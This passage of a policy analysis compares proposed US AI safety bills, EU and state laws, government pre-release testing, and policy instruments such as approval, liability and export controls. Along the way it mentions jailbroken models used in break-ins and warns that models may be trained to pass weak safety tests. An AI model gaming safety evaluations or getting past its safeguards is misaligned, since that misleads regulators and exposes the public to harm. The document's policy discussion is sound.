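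| How fast | Only once the government steps in | Before release, since no model may go out without approval | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The bills differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it was with Fable 5 in June. The FRONTIER Act would let a model go on sale unless officials found reason to block it, while the MONITOR Act would keep it off the market until officials were satisfied. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary procedure works much like the licence that section 3(c) rules out.

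The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. The other two bills concentrate on release, but the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had never been released. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs puts it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It could take effect within hours on a hosted model, but for open weights the Secretary would have to use it before publication.

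The definitions in a law could matter as much as the powers it grants. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a gang used a bypassed model for 1,000 break-ins that cost $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Britain's cybersecurity agency has described attacks of roughly this kind.

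Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk. This standard would probably have prevented the June recall, since nobody has shown publicly that the reported jailbreak came close to meeting it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The main difficulty is the requirement that the risk be imminent, because officials can seldom show before a launch that an attack is about to happen.

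A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, applies only after release. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic showed in June that it could already do this with a hosted model. A developer of an open-weight model could not comply once people had downloaded the weights, so a strict reading of the bill would forbid publishing the weights of any model it covers.

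None of these bills is close to becoming law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican backer.

### Duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Article 55 requires developers to test such models, including by red-teaming, and to assess and reduce their risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and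 nuclear weapons among the risks they must assess.

Developers don't need the EU's approval before a release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make them restrict or withdraw a model and to fine them up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, based on its third-quarter revenue rate. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from these rules.

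California's law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The state does not decide which safeguards are good enough, but it can fine a company that breaks its own plan. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois has also passed a law focused on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

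These laws would reveal little about jailbreaks that have not yet hurt anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, which an earlier federal draft did not. Anthropic therefore probably would not have had to report the technique that Amazon's researchers found in June. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

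### Government testers depend on permission

Government testers can examine classified threats that private auditors may not know about, and they don't depend on developers for income. The United States has the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain has AISI, whose reports have led developers to fix weaknesses.

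The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release only if developers let it. In September Anthropic gave similar American organisations early access to Mythos 5.1 but declined to submit the model to AISI, according to a Financial Times report that Kelly (2026) summarises in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and it prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

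Anthropic may have had reasons other than avoiding scrutiny. Three months earlier, the US government had treated foreign access to Mythos 5 as an export that needed a licence. Under the June order, US officials may also see a covered model before other trusted partners, presumably including a British institute. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the US government might prefer to leave foreign testers out.

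Whatever the reason, the exclusion shut out a team that had extended a jailbreak of Fable 5 to agentic work within days. It also gave British officials less warning of what the new model could do to British hospitals and banks. Voluntary access also lets a developer choose which version to submit, when, and with which protections switched on, and it gives testers who want to be invited back a reason to be tactful in public.

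American testers face pressure from their own government. In November, sources told the Associated Press that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). A legal right of access would protect testers from developers, but to be protected from politicians they would also need the right to publish their findings without political approval, except for details that would help attackers.

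### What each instrument changes

The main policy instruments act on different terms of the earlier formula.

| Instrument | Main effect | Delay | Secrecy | Advantage to large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Lowers q, the chance of getting past the safeguards, if the developer repairs what testers find | Days to months | High with classified tests | They can afford staff with security clearances |
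| Approval | Removes both the benefit (B) and the harm if officials refuse | Weeks, or no end date | Depends on whether officials publish reasons | They can afford long applications |
| Liability | Raises χ, the developer's share of the harm | None before release, years in court | Lawyers may discourage written warnings | They can pay damages or buy insurance |
| Export controls | Lower the number of attempts (N) from abroad, and B with it | Immediate shutdown | High in June | Selected partners regained access first |
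| Hardening targets | Lowers H, the harm each successful attempt adds | None for the release | Unrepaired flaws must stay secret | Small, if help reaches small defenders |

Testing makes the estimates of q and H more reliable, but it protects people only if someone acts on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in a proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. If a law requires companies to pass a poor test, they will train their models to pass it, and the public will be falsely reassured.

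Requiring approval before release is the strongest instrument, and its mistakes are the hardest to see. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they will face hearings if a model they approved is later used in a disaster but will seldom hear from the people a rejected model would have helped. They could also favour companies that please the government, and licensing would give them more opportunities to do so than a one-off order. Approval makes the most sense for open weights, because no later decision can undo their release.

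Liability gives developers a financial reason to choose safeguards themselves. In the earlier example, a $20 million safeguard was worth buying for society but not for a developer that bore only a tenth of the harm. If the law made the developer bear half of the harm, the safeguard would save it $25 million a year, and it would buy the safeguard without a regulator's order. However, a victim must first show which model the attacker used, and often can't tell from the traces of the attack. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. The rule clearly applies to an agent that breaks into a company by accident, but courts would have to decide whether it also applies to a jailbroken model that does what an attacker asks.

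Export controls take effect quickly, but they restrict users by nationality instead of intent. They block a Canadian hospital with a legitimate use for the model while leaving an American criminal's access intact. If a developer cannot check users' citizenship, the controls can also cut off everyone, as the June recall showed.

Hardening the likely targets is the only one of the five that protects people no matter which model an attacker uses. If better defences halved H in the earlier example, they would save $50 million a year with a hosted model and $5 billion a year in the case with no safeguards or monitoring. The June order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse that checks reported flaws and coordinates repairs. For biological weapons,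 the equivalent would include requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

The drawback is that repairs are slow. Glasswing's partners found flaws far faster than anyone recorded repairs, and a clearinghouse does not give a rural hospital the staff to install those repairs. A collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves. Ropes & Gray adds that companies may hesitate to contribute if a court could later demand the records. Governments can start this work before they agree on any standard for releases, but it will not protect many people from a model released next month.

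### China and the case for binding limits

Opponents fear that binding rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. In the June order, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The argument has some force because the lead is small. By Raschka's estimate, the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind in early December. A 90-day review of every American model would leave the public with hosted models hardly better than one anyone could download.

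A three-month review before release would delay sales more than research. The developer could use the model internally and train its successor during the wait, and later models could still appear at the same intervals, each three months late. The lost revenue would still affect the race somewhat, because it pays for research. But if Moonshot trained on Fable's answers, as the White House's science adviser alleged, delaying American releases would also slow Chinese developers.

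The objection is stronger against limits on development itself. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's testing centre restrict how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If China accepted no similar limit, its developers could use the time to catch up. Supporters of such limits must believe either that China would eventually agree to them or that winning the race with an uncontrollable model would be worse than losing some of the lead.

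Supporters of binding rules doubt that companies will restrain themselves when restraint becomes expensive. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Schiff argues that every company should be required to have independent monitors (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such a requirement would also help careful developers, who would no longer lose customers to rivals that skip the tests.

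The lack of good tests is a reason to write narrow rules, but waiting for perfect tests would take too long. Within about five months of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, newer models could break into the AISI network that it had failed to breach. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait is more than three times as long. A law could start by requiring developers to publish, before release, results that testers can already measure, such as how many hours a skilled team with fixed access needs to find a universal jailbreak. It should not require models to be free of jailbreaks, because no developer could meet that standard.
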